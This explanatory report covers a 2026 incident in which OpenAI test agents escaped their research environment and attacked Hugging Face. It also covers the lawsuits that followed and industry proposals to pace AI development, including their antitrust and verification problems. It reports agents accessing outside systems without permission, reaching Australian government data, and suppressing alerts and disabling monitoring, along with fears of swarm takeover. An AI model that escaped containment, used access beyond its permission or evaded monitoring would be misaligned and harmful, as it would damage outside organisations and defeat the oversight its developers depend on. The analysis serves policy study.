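In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report, also from August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, according to MK.ru's *НКО подала в суд на OpenAI из-за взлома Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and it announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging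 Face told it about the attack.

The courts must now consider whether OpenAI had earlier warnings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had left the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. The difference between ignoring and missing signs matters because a company that saw them and carried on may have been reckless, while one that failed to look may only have been negligent. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a non-profit group that sued OpenAI in September makes the stronger claim that the company knew its agents were out of control.

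OpenAI has accepted some responsibility but no legal fault. It acknowledged that the agents were its own and published technical and independent reports. It called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That may be true of the agents' individual actions, but people at OpenAI chose the models, the test and the level of supervision, and the lawsuits are about those choices.

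*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from an AI supply chain: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. OpenAI did more to stop and prevent harm than to correct or compensate for it. It restricted access to the research model, as TheWrap reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and later promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. It also paused some of its training.

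Correcting the harm is more difficult, because nobody can undo the reading of private data. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that Hugging Face confirmed the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, though its other models, applications and software packages were unaffected. According to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation, saying that his company had neither the time nor the resources for a legal fight.

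### Who took OpenAI to court

The victim did not sue, so a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a case against OpenAI on 29 September. It wants a court to forbid the company from letting its technology enter other people's computers without authorisation. It argues that OpenAI broke a Californian law on computer access and that the state's Unfair Competition Law entitles the group to sue. OpenAI calls the suit baseless.

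The weakest part of the group's case may be its right to sue. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally must show they lost money or property, and the group says no AI agent attacked it. If the court dismisses the case for that reason, it will not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

The state doesn't have this problem. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. On 16 November he sued, claiming that OpenAI had violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which California law defines as harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both laws apply to any business and neither was written for AI. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

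Bonta is asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI companies would together pay $400,000. If it counted one for each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, they would pay $3.5 million. Neither sum would do much to deter a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta also wants a court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct, and these remedies could affect it much more.

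### The other incidents and the Australian websites

OpenAI itself gave the figure of more than 80 to the Attorney General's office. It refers to losses of control during testing, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, and some may have been minor. According to SGGP, which cites NBC News, the complaint states that OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public.

OpenAI had said on 16 September that it would disclose such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". It may still have been investigating some of the cases, so the gap between 27 and 80 does not prove that it broke this promise. The gap does show how little outsiders can learn from voluntary disclosure, because until the state asked, only OpenAI could judge whether the remaining 50 or more incidents mattered.

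According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. TheWrap reports that the state's complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases that contained sensitive health information.

The allegation gives the month the models got the data, but a court would also want to know when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, it went on testing despite a clear warning that its agents could reach other organisations' systems, and that decision would be hard to defend. If it found out only later, perhaps while reviewing old records after July, the incident would instead be evidence of poor monitoring.

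The affected Australians would also find it harder to get a remedy than Hugging Face would. They had no contract with OpenAI, and they may not know that a model accessed their information. A Californian court could order OpenAI to change its testing, which would protect Australians as well, but the penalties would go to public funds in California.

### A gap in the law or a failure by one company

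The problem of many hands does not explain the attack on Hugging Face very well, because OpenAI built the models, designed the test and ran the agents. It held all the roles that the hospital example divides among a developer, a vendor and a hospital, and it didn't need a supplier to tell it which safeguards it had removed. Responsibility may still have been unclear inside OpenAI, but confusion among a company's staff doesn't normally excuse the company. California has named 100 unidentified defendants besides the two OpenAI companies, so that it can add other responsible parties later.

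OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, and Bonta has said that his office was also examining Anthropic, but it is a poor defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats lost barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. They argued that few tugs carried radios, but the court held them liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every laboratory knew that its agents might escape from tests, each had a reason to test them more carefully.

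OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also argued that safety depends on society as a whole. They compared AI safeguards to road safety, which relies on seat belts, better roads and traffic laws as well as on carmakers. The comparison is reasonable for products that millions of people use, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face much less well. These agents were still in testing, so the responsibility for containing them fell mainly on their developer.

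The law also had gaps, mainly in disclosure and oversight. California's reporting duty may not have covered the July attack, since nobody was hurt. It might cover a discovery OpenAI reported in early October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, but only if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Europe, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

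Because of that exemption, it matters whether OpenAI had released the experimental model. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement for a coalition of 15 states, says OpenAI "released" it. California describes an experiment in OpenAI's research environment, as does OpenAI. If that account is right, the attack came from the stage of development that the European rules cover least.

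On the evidence so far, the attack itself looks more like a failure by one identifiable company than a gap in responsibility between several. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Even if competition encouraged that culture, as it influenced the engineers at Uber, OpenAI still chose how to run its tests. The supply-chain problem would have been much more serious if a customer's agent, built on OpenAI's model by a third company, had carried out the same attack. The 2026 cases are therefore little evidence of how well courts would divide responsibility along a supply chain.

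The incidents of 2026 show that a clear wrongdoer does not ensure that anyone will act. Hugging Face had the strongest private claim but did not sue. The group that sued first may lack the right to sue. California's Attorney General had the power to sue and did so four months after the attack, but no law required him to.

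## The 2026 attempt to slow development jointly

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. They wanted pacing, in which developers keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. This was a rare chance to see, outside a laboratory, whether developers race regardless of what their rivals do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or hold back once they can count on their rivals to do the same, as in a stag hunt.

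### Holding back alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The lead matters because a developer that is four months ahead can pause for six weeks and still be first, while one that is two weeks ahead will probably lose its place. Under the new policy, Anthropic is therefore least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when Askell and colleagues expect companies to gain most by cutting corners. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, argued that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they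 now said left them no choice.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. In June, Anthropic also said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, in a statement quoted by Lawfare. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

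In July, employees of several leading developers signed a letter as individuals that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. According to The AI Daily Brief, they asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing. Insiders were thus saying that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone, which is true in both games.

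Soon afterwards, OpenAI slowed down on its own. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Agents escaped from a test environment again in September, and Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training again. After two such failures, OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since another attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers even if every rival kept going.

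### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI was starting to speed up the development of further AI (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because researchers could not learn much about such dangers from the weaker models of that time. They could learn a great deal from current models, so he thought an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk.

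| Step in Amodei's plan | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers with access like an employee's check whether a company keeps its safety commitments | Each company separately |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Competitors together, with government support |
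| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it | Governments |

Lawyers at Holland & Knight give an example of the second step. Developers could agree that any model able to exploit software weaknesses at a certain success rate must pass particular alignment tests before they develop it further or release it. They could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.

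Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, on terms described in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could talk to staff directly. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. These are better terms than METR had for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI had to approve before publication. Infobae also observes that Anthropic had promised only to let others check its work, and that slowing down still depended on its rivals.

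Outside evaluation is still useful in itself, because rivals need promises they can verify. Each company can admit evaluators without an agreement with a competitor. If the evaluators are free to report what they see, rivals get reliable information about one another without exchanging it directly.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and said his company would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to a standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety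 Concerns* (2026).

The supporters did not all want the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents OpenAI was still testing. It would also do nothing about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

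### Why an agreement on pace may be illegal

The second step could break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts read as a ban on unreasonable restraints. According to Holland & Knight's lawyers, courts condemn some agreements between competitors automatically, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

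An agreement on pace could count as a restriction of output. If the four largest carmakers agreed to release new models every six years instead of every three, prices might stay the same, but customers would get worse cars than competition would have given them. AI developers who agreed to improve their models more slowly would be doing something similar.

Good motives may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a national engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1990, the Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers who wanted higher fees for defending poor people, although better pay might have improved their clients' defence. Developers would therefore have difficulty if they argued only that competition is dangerous. They would have a better chance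 if they could show that a common standard made their products safer and so more valuable to customers.

Section 1 also applies only to agreements. A company may slow down by itself, and several may do so in the same month, as long as each decides independently. Several kinds of cooperation fall between independent decisions and an agreement to slow down, and they carry different legal risks.

| What developers do | Likely legal position |
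|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because it has agreed nothing with a competitor |
| Companies exchange signs of an attack or ways to block it | Unlikely to raise concerns if they share only technical information |
| Companies test unreleased models together or pool safety research | Probably lawful if well designed, but less certain |
| Companies discuss release dates or spending on training | Risky, because these are decisions on which they compete |
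| Companies agree to slow down together | Possibly illegal per se |

The second row follows a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to an article on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, the statement covers technical information such as attack signatures and defensive measures. It does not cover prices, output or strategic plans, so it offers developers little help with an agreement on pace.

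A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The letter reduces the risk of a government lawsuit. It doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, although a court may find the department's reasoning persuasive. Agencies can explain how they will enforce the law, but only Congress can create a new exemption.

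### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued almost at once, filing *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege a single violation of Section 1 and want to represent subscribers across the country. They are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

Cartel cases usually depend on evidence of secret dealings, but this complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, and they cite the companies' own statements as evidence. Amodei had written that the government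 would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days after the essay, Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Developers in a stag hunt have to tell one another that they will hold back if the others do, and the plaintiffs regard such an exchange as an illegal contract. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the engineers' case. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down independently or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies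 asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But the July letter described slowing down independently as difficult, and a new law could take years.

The plaintiffs must prove that an agreement exists and that it harmed them, and both are difficult. Altman may only have been sharing an opinion when he wrote that he agreed with Amodei. As for the harm, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same price for a product that improves less than it should. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription would have been worth $21 with full competition. A million subscribers would lose $12 million in a year, which the court would triple to $36 million. But the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would otherwise have been, and they concede that the slowdown had not yet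 affected any product when they sued.

Later releases make it harder to show that subscribers were harmed. Anthropic released new versions of two of its models on 9 November. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary. Companies that had agreed to slow down could still have released these models, but a jury might doubt that subscribers had lost anything.

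The case is at an early stage, and the court has scheduled the initial case conference for 23 December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and relied on an arbitration clause, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the companies broke the law.

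### Legal cover or a moat

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter developers from working together on safety, even when this was clearly beneficial. In 2026, Amodei publicly asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for safety conversations would not necessarily cover a decision to delay models.

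Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat is an advantage that keeps new competitors out. A slowdown by the leading companies alone would be a poor moat, since it would give smaller rivals time to catch up. Regulation could be a better one, because the cost of compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million safety audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Amodei's answer, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, is that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Such exemptions would meet much of Ferguson's objection, as long as Congress kept them.

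Other critics worry less about newcomers than about the leading companies' power over everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't trust the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. An equal slowdown by every developer would keep the leading company in the lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

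Some former officials think existing law allows what safety requires. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that the law covers dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any leading developer that has a concern.

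They are probably right about sharing information on attacks and about much joint testing, but their argument about pace is less convincing. Kanter added that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, but the July signatories, who work at those companies, thought competition made it hard to slow down alone. Officials still have reason to be suspicious. In a cartel, as in a stag hunt, each company holds back because the others do. A cartel harms customers, while a safety agreement may benefit the public, but an enforcer who sees only the agreement can't easily tell which it is. If a public authority set the pace, companies would not need to agree on one among themselves. This would meet most of the objections, but not those of people who distrust the authority. Freedom Bunker quotes one, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning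 AI and none about aligning the officials who would control it.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

President Trump was not interested at first. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But on 29 September, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight.

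CNA reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

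None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop its models. They help coordination mainly because all six companies know the dates, so each can check early in 2027 whether the others kept their promises. If one company missed the deadline without consequences, its rivals would have a reason to miss the next one. Meta's signature is also useful, since Zuckerberg had doubted the need for a general slowdown.

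The accord doesn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If he is right and Chinese developers don't slow down, three American delays of 90 days each could use up most of the lead. He therefore wants to combine talks with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The restrictions could give American companies more time to be careful, but they also make it easier for Beijing to see pacing as an attempt to hold China back. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

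After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned a further exchange by November. An incident channel could prevent one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But neither side would learn from it how fast the other was training new models, so it provides little of the assurance that a joint slowdown needs.

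### Anthropic's delay

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), these would require risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Authorities could stop the training or use of a model that fell short.

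Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

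Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He thinks these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone might lose its whole lead. The wait he wants for all of them is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying alone, although the trial doesn't show the longest wait Anthropic would accept by itself.

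Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay was not new, since Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. But the prospectus makes the claim more believable, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Embedded evaluators could give rivals similar confirmation. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

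Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that four non-profit organisations sued the five companies in November, asking a Californian court to halt new models until safety measures catch up. Some of these companies are also being sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A court order against all five would assure each company that the other four had to halt too, without any agreement between them, but it would not apply to developers in China.

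### Which game the companies were in

Anthropic held back Mythos and delayed its next model, and OpenAI paused training. These decisions are evidence against a pure race, in which developers always do best by racing. But they don't fit the simple stag hunt either, in which a developer that holds back alone gets the worst payoff. Anthropic had a lead when it held back Mythos, OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, and most of the delays were short. The companies seem willing to hold back alone when they would lose little or their own risk is high, and to want assurance that others will hold back too before they do more.

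The appeals for joint restraint fit a stag hunt, but they are weaker evidence of one than the pauses are, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same appeals. Admitting evaluators is somewhat better evidence than the appeals, because a company that planned to break its promises would have reason to keep evaluators out. But Anthropic had not promised any particular pace in September, so evaluators could not have caught it going too fast.

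The companies may also differ in whether they would slow down if their rivals did. Musk expected research to continue at full speed, and Google kept releasing new models. If either would keep racing whatever its rivals did, assurance among the others would not be enough for a joint slowdown. The events of 2026 don't settle this, because no developer has yet had reliable evidence that all its main rivals were holding back.

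A joint slowdown would also leave open who does the safety research. Amodei wants developers to use the extra time to improve alignment, but each developer can wait for others to publish methods it can use. He relies partly on reputation to counter this. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says rivals then take more interest in those practices. Reputation rewards work that job candidates can see and admire. It gives companies less reason to do dull or secret work, such as checking a shared tool for weaknesses, and each could slow down as agreed while waiting for another to do that work.

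## Arrangements that give someone a duty to act

Other industries have also had to find someone to do safety work that everyone left to others, and assure companies that their rivals would do their share. Their arrangements address different failures.

| What is missing | Arrangement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that others will act too | Promises that bind only when enough parties have made them | Crowdfunding, laboratory experiments, American election law |
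| Knowledge of what others plan to do | A register of plans that parties file in advance | A 2026 proposal for AI |
| An owner for the task | A named officer, agency or inspectorate | Banking, infrastructure, public health, nuclear power |
| Joint expertise | A standing team with its own budget and powers | Aviation |

### Promises that bind only together

In an assurance contract, people commit to doing something only if enough others commit too. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, works this way, collecting the money people pledge to a project only if the pledges reach a target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could one day make similar commitments to avoid risky work as long as others avoid it too. Developers could also try this.

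In the earlier stag hunt, all four developers raced even when each thought each of the others was 90% likely to show restraint. Suppose they can now sign a promise that takes effect only when all four have signed. The table gives developer A's payoffs.

| What the other three do | A restrains without conditions | A signs the conditional promise | A refuses and races |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |
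| At least one refuses and races | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Signing is never worse for A than racing, and it is better if the others sign. A can't end up restraining itself alone, so it no longer has to estimate how likely they are to sign. But if A expects another developer to refuse, it gains nothing by signing and may not bother. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that the organiser of such a contract could pay the signatories a small bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of 0.1, A would get 3.1 by signing even if another developer refused.

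The promise also works in a prisoner's dilemma, where A would get 5 by racing against three restrained rivals. A can't get the 5 by refusing to sign, because its refusal releases the others from their promises and they race too. A therefore gets 4 if it signs and 3 if it refuses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome a prisoner's dilemma but an unconditional one is not. A rival that knew A would hold back regardless would still do better by racing.

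*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) provides some experimental support for this. In the experiment, 195 people played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or invest them, and every investment paid 6 points to each of the five players. Investing left the investor 4 points worse off but the group 20 points better off. In some groups, players just decided whether to invest. In others, they could offer to invest on the condition that at least a certain number of other players did, and a computer then carried out as many investments as everyone's conditions allowed.

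Over the last ten rounds, players who could set conditions invested 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. In a harder version, each player had a 20% chance of getting no benefit from the investments, and nobody knew which of the others this affected. Among players who did benefit, those who could set conditions invested 81% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest. But investment collapsed at the end of this version, partly because some players tried to free ride on an agreement that needed all its members.

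In a later version by the same research group, *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, players could also choose how much to contribute. When they knew one another's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning no player could have done better without another doing worse. The biggest difference from AI is that the computer enforced every promise, so participants could offer little but could not break an offer they had made.

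### How many must sign

If a promise takes effect only when every developer signs, each developer has a veto. This is why Tech Trenches could describe Anthropic's conditional offer as a pledge that never has to be kept. A lower threshold is easier to reach but lets someone stay out. In Reischmann's game, each player earns 30 points if all five invest. If only four invest, they earn 24 each and the fifth earns 34. Each player would therefore prefer to be the one who doesn't invest, once the other four are willing to go ahead anyway.

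Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose conditional promises with several steps. Each country would pass a law that binds it only once other countries have passed matching laws. In their example, country A offers to cut carbon emissions by 1 billion tonnes for every 2 billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. If D passed no law, the other three could reach only 26 billion, and none of them would have to cut anything. Adding a second, easier step to the offers would prevent this.

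Developers could each promise to wait before using a new model to build the next one, and to wait longer if more developers do the same. Suppose there are four developers, and A, B and C each promise to wait 30 days if at least two others do, and 90 days if all three others wait 90. If D makes the same promise, all four wait 90 days. If D will wait only 30 days, they all wait 30. If D refuses to wait, A, B and C still wait 30 days. D may then gain on them, but each accepted that risk when it set its condition.

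Heitzig and colleagues tested their idea only in simulations. Software agents that could make conditional offers did better than agents that could not negotiate, though they fell short of the best possible result. The results in a more realistic climate model were inconclusive, and all the simulations assumed that countries would obey their own laws.

The proposal was inspired by an agreement among American states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The agreement takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and the agreement has still not taken effect. Conditional promises like this one are safe to sign partly because the signers may never have to do anything.

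### What verification must add

Once all four developers have signed, each knows the others have promised, but they may still cheat. Suppose each of the three besides A has a 20% chance of racing in secret. The chance that all three keep their word is 0.8³, or about 51%, so A can expect only 2.05 by keeping its own, less than it would get if everyone raced. Without checks, keeping its word makes sense for A only if it thinks each of the others is at least 91% likely to comply, the same level of trust it needed before anyone signed.

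Now suppose that inspectors catch a breach with probability v, early enough for A to start racing again and get 3. Keeping its word is then worth

0.512 × 4 + 0.488 × 3v,

which exceeds 3 when v is above 65%. The inspectors don't have to be perfect, but they must catch about two breaches in three before the cheat has gained a decisive lead.

Such arrangements may be hard to make work in AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. A scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, described in Lawfare, specifies the first two. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes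 when the developers have dealt with the danger and the model meets defined safety thresholds. The standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed might settle disputes. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, developers would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. But a check before launch would miss a model that a developer secretly trained for its own use.

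Lawfare also notes that the antitrust risk of such a scheme depends on how much commitment it requires. A developer's promise must be binding to reassure rivals, but a binding agreement between competitors is more likely to be illegal. Conditional laws like those Heitzig and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, since governments would make the commitments.

The safety policies that developers published before 2026 provided little assurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would stop development if their safeguards proved insufficient. No company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for instance, said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic, one of the four highest scorers, weakened its promise a few months later.

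Employees could also make conditional promises. A forum post from May 2026, *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race?*, proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at every leading developer do the same. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company. This would show a worried researcher how many others were willing to act, but the organisers would have to verify where signatories worked without revealing their identities. A researcher who walked out could lose her job, and one on a work visa might have only 60 days to find another sponsor. The pledge is only a proposal for others to take up, so there is no evidence yet that researchers would sign.

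### Filing plans before an emergency

Parties can be willing to act and still fail because they don't know what the others will do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies focus on preventing harm and leave the response to improvisation. It proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run.

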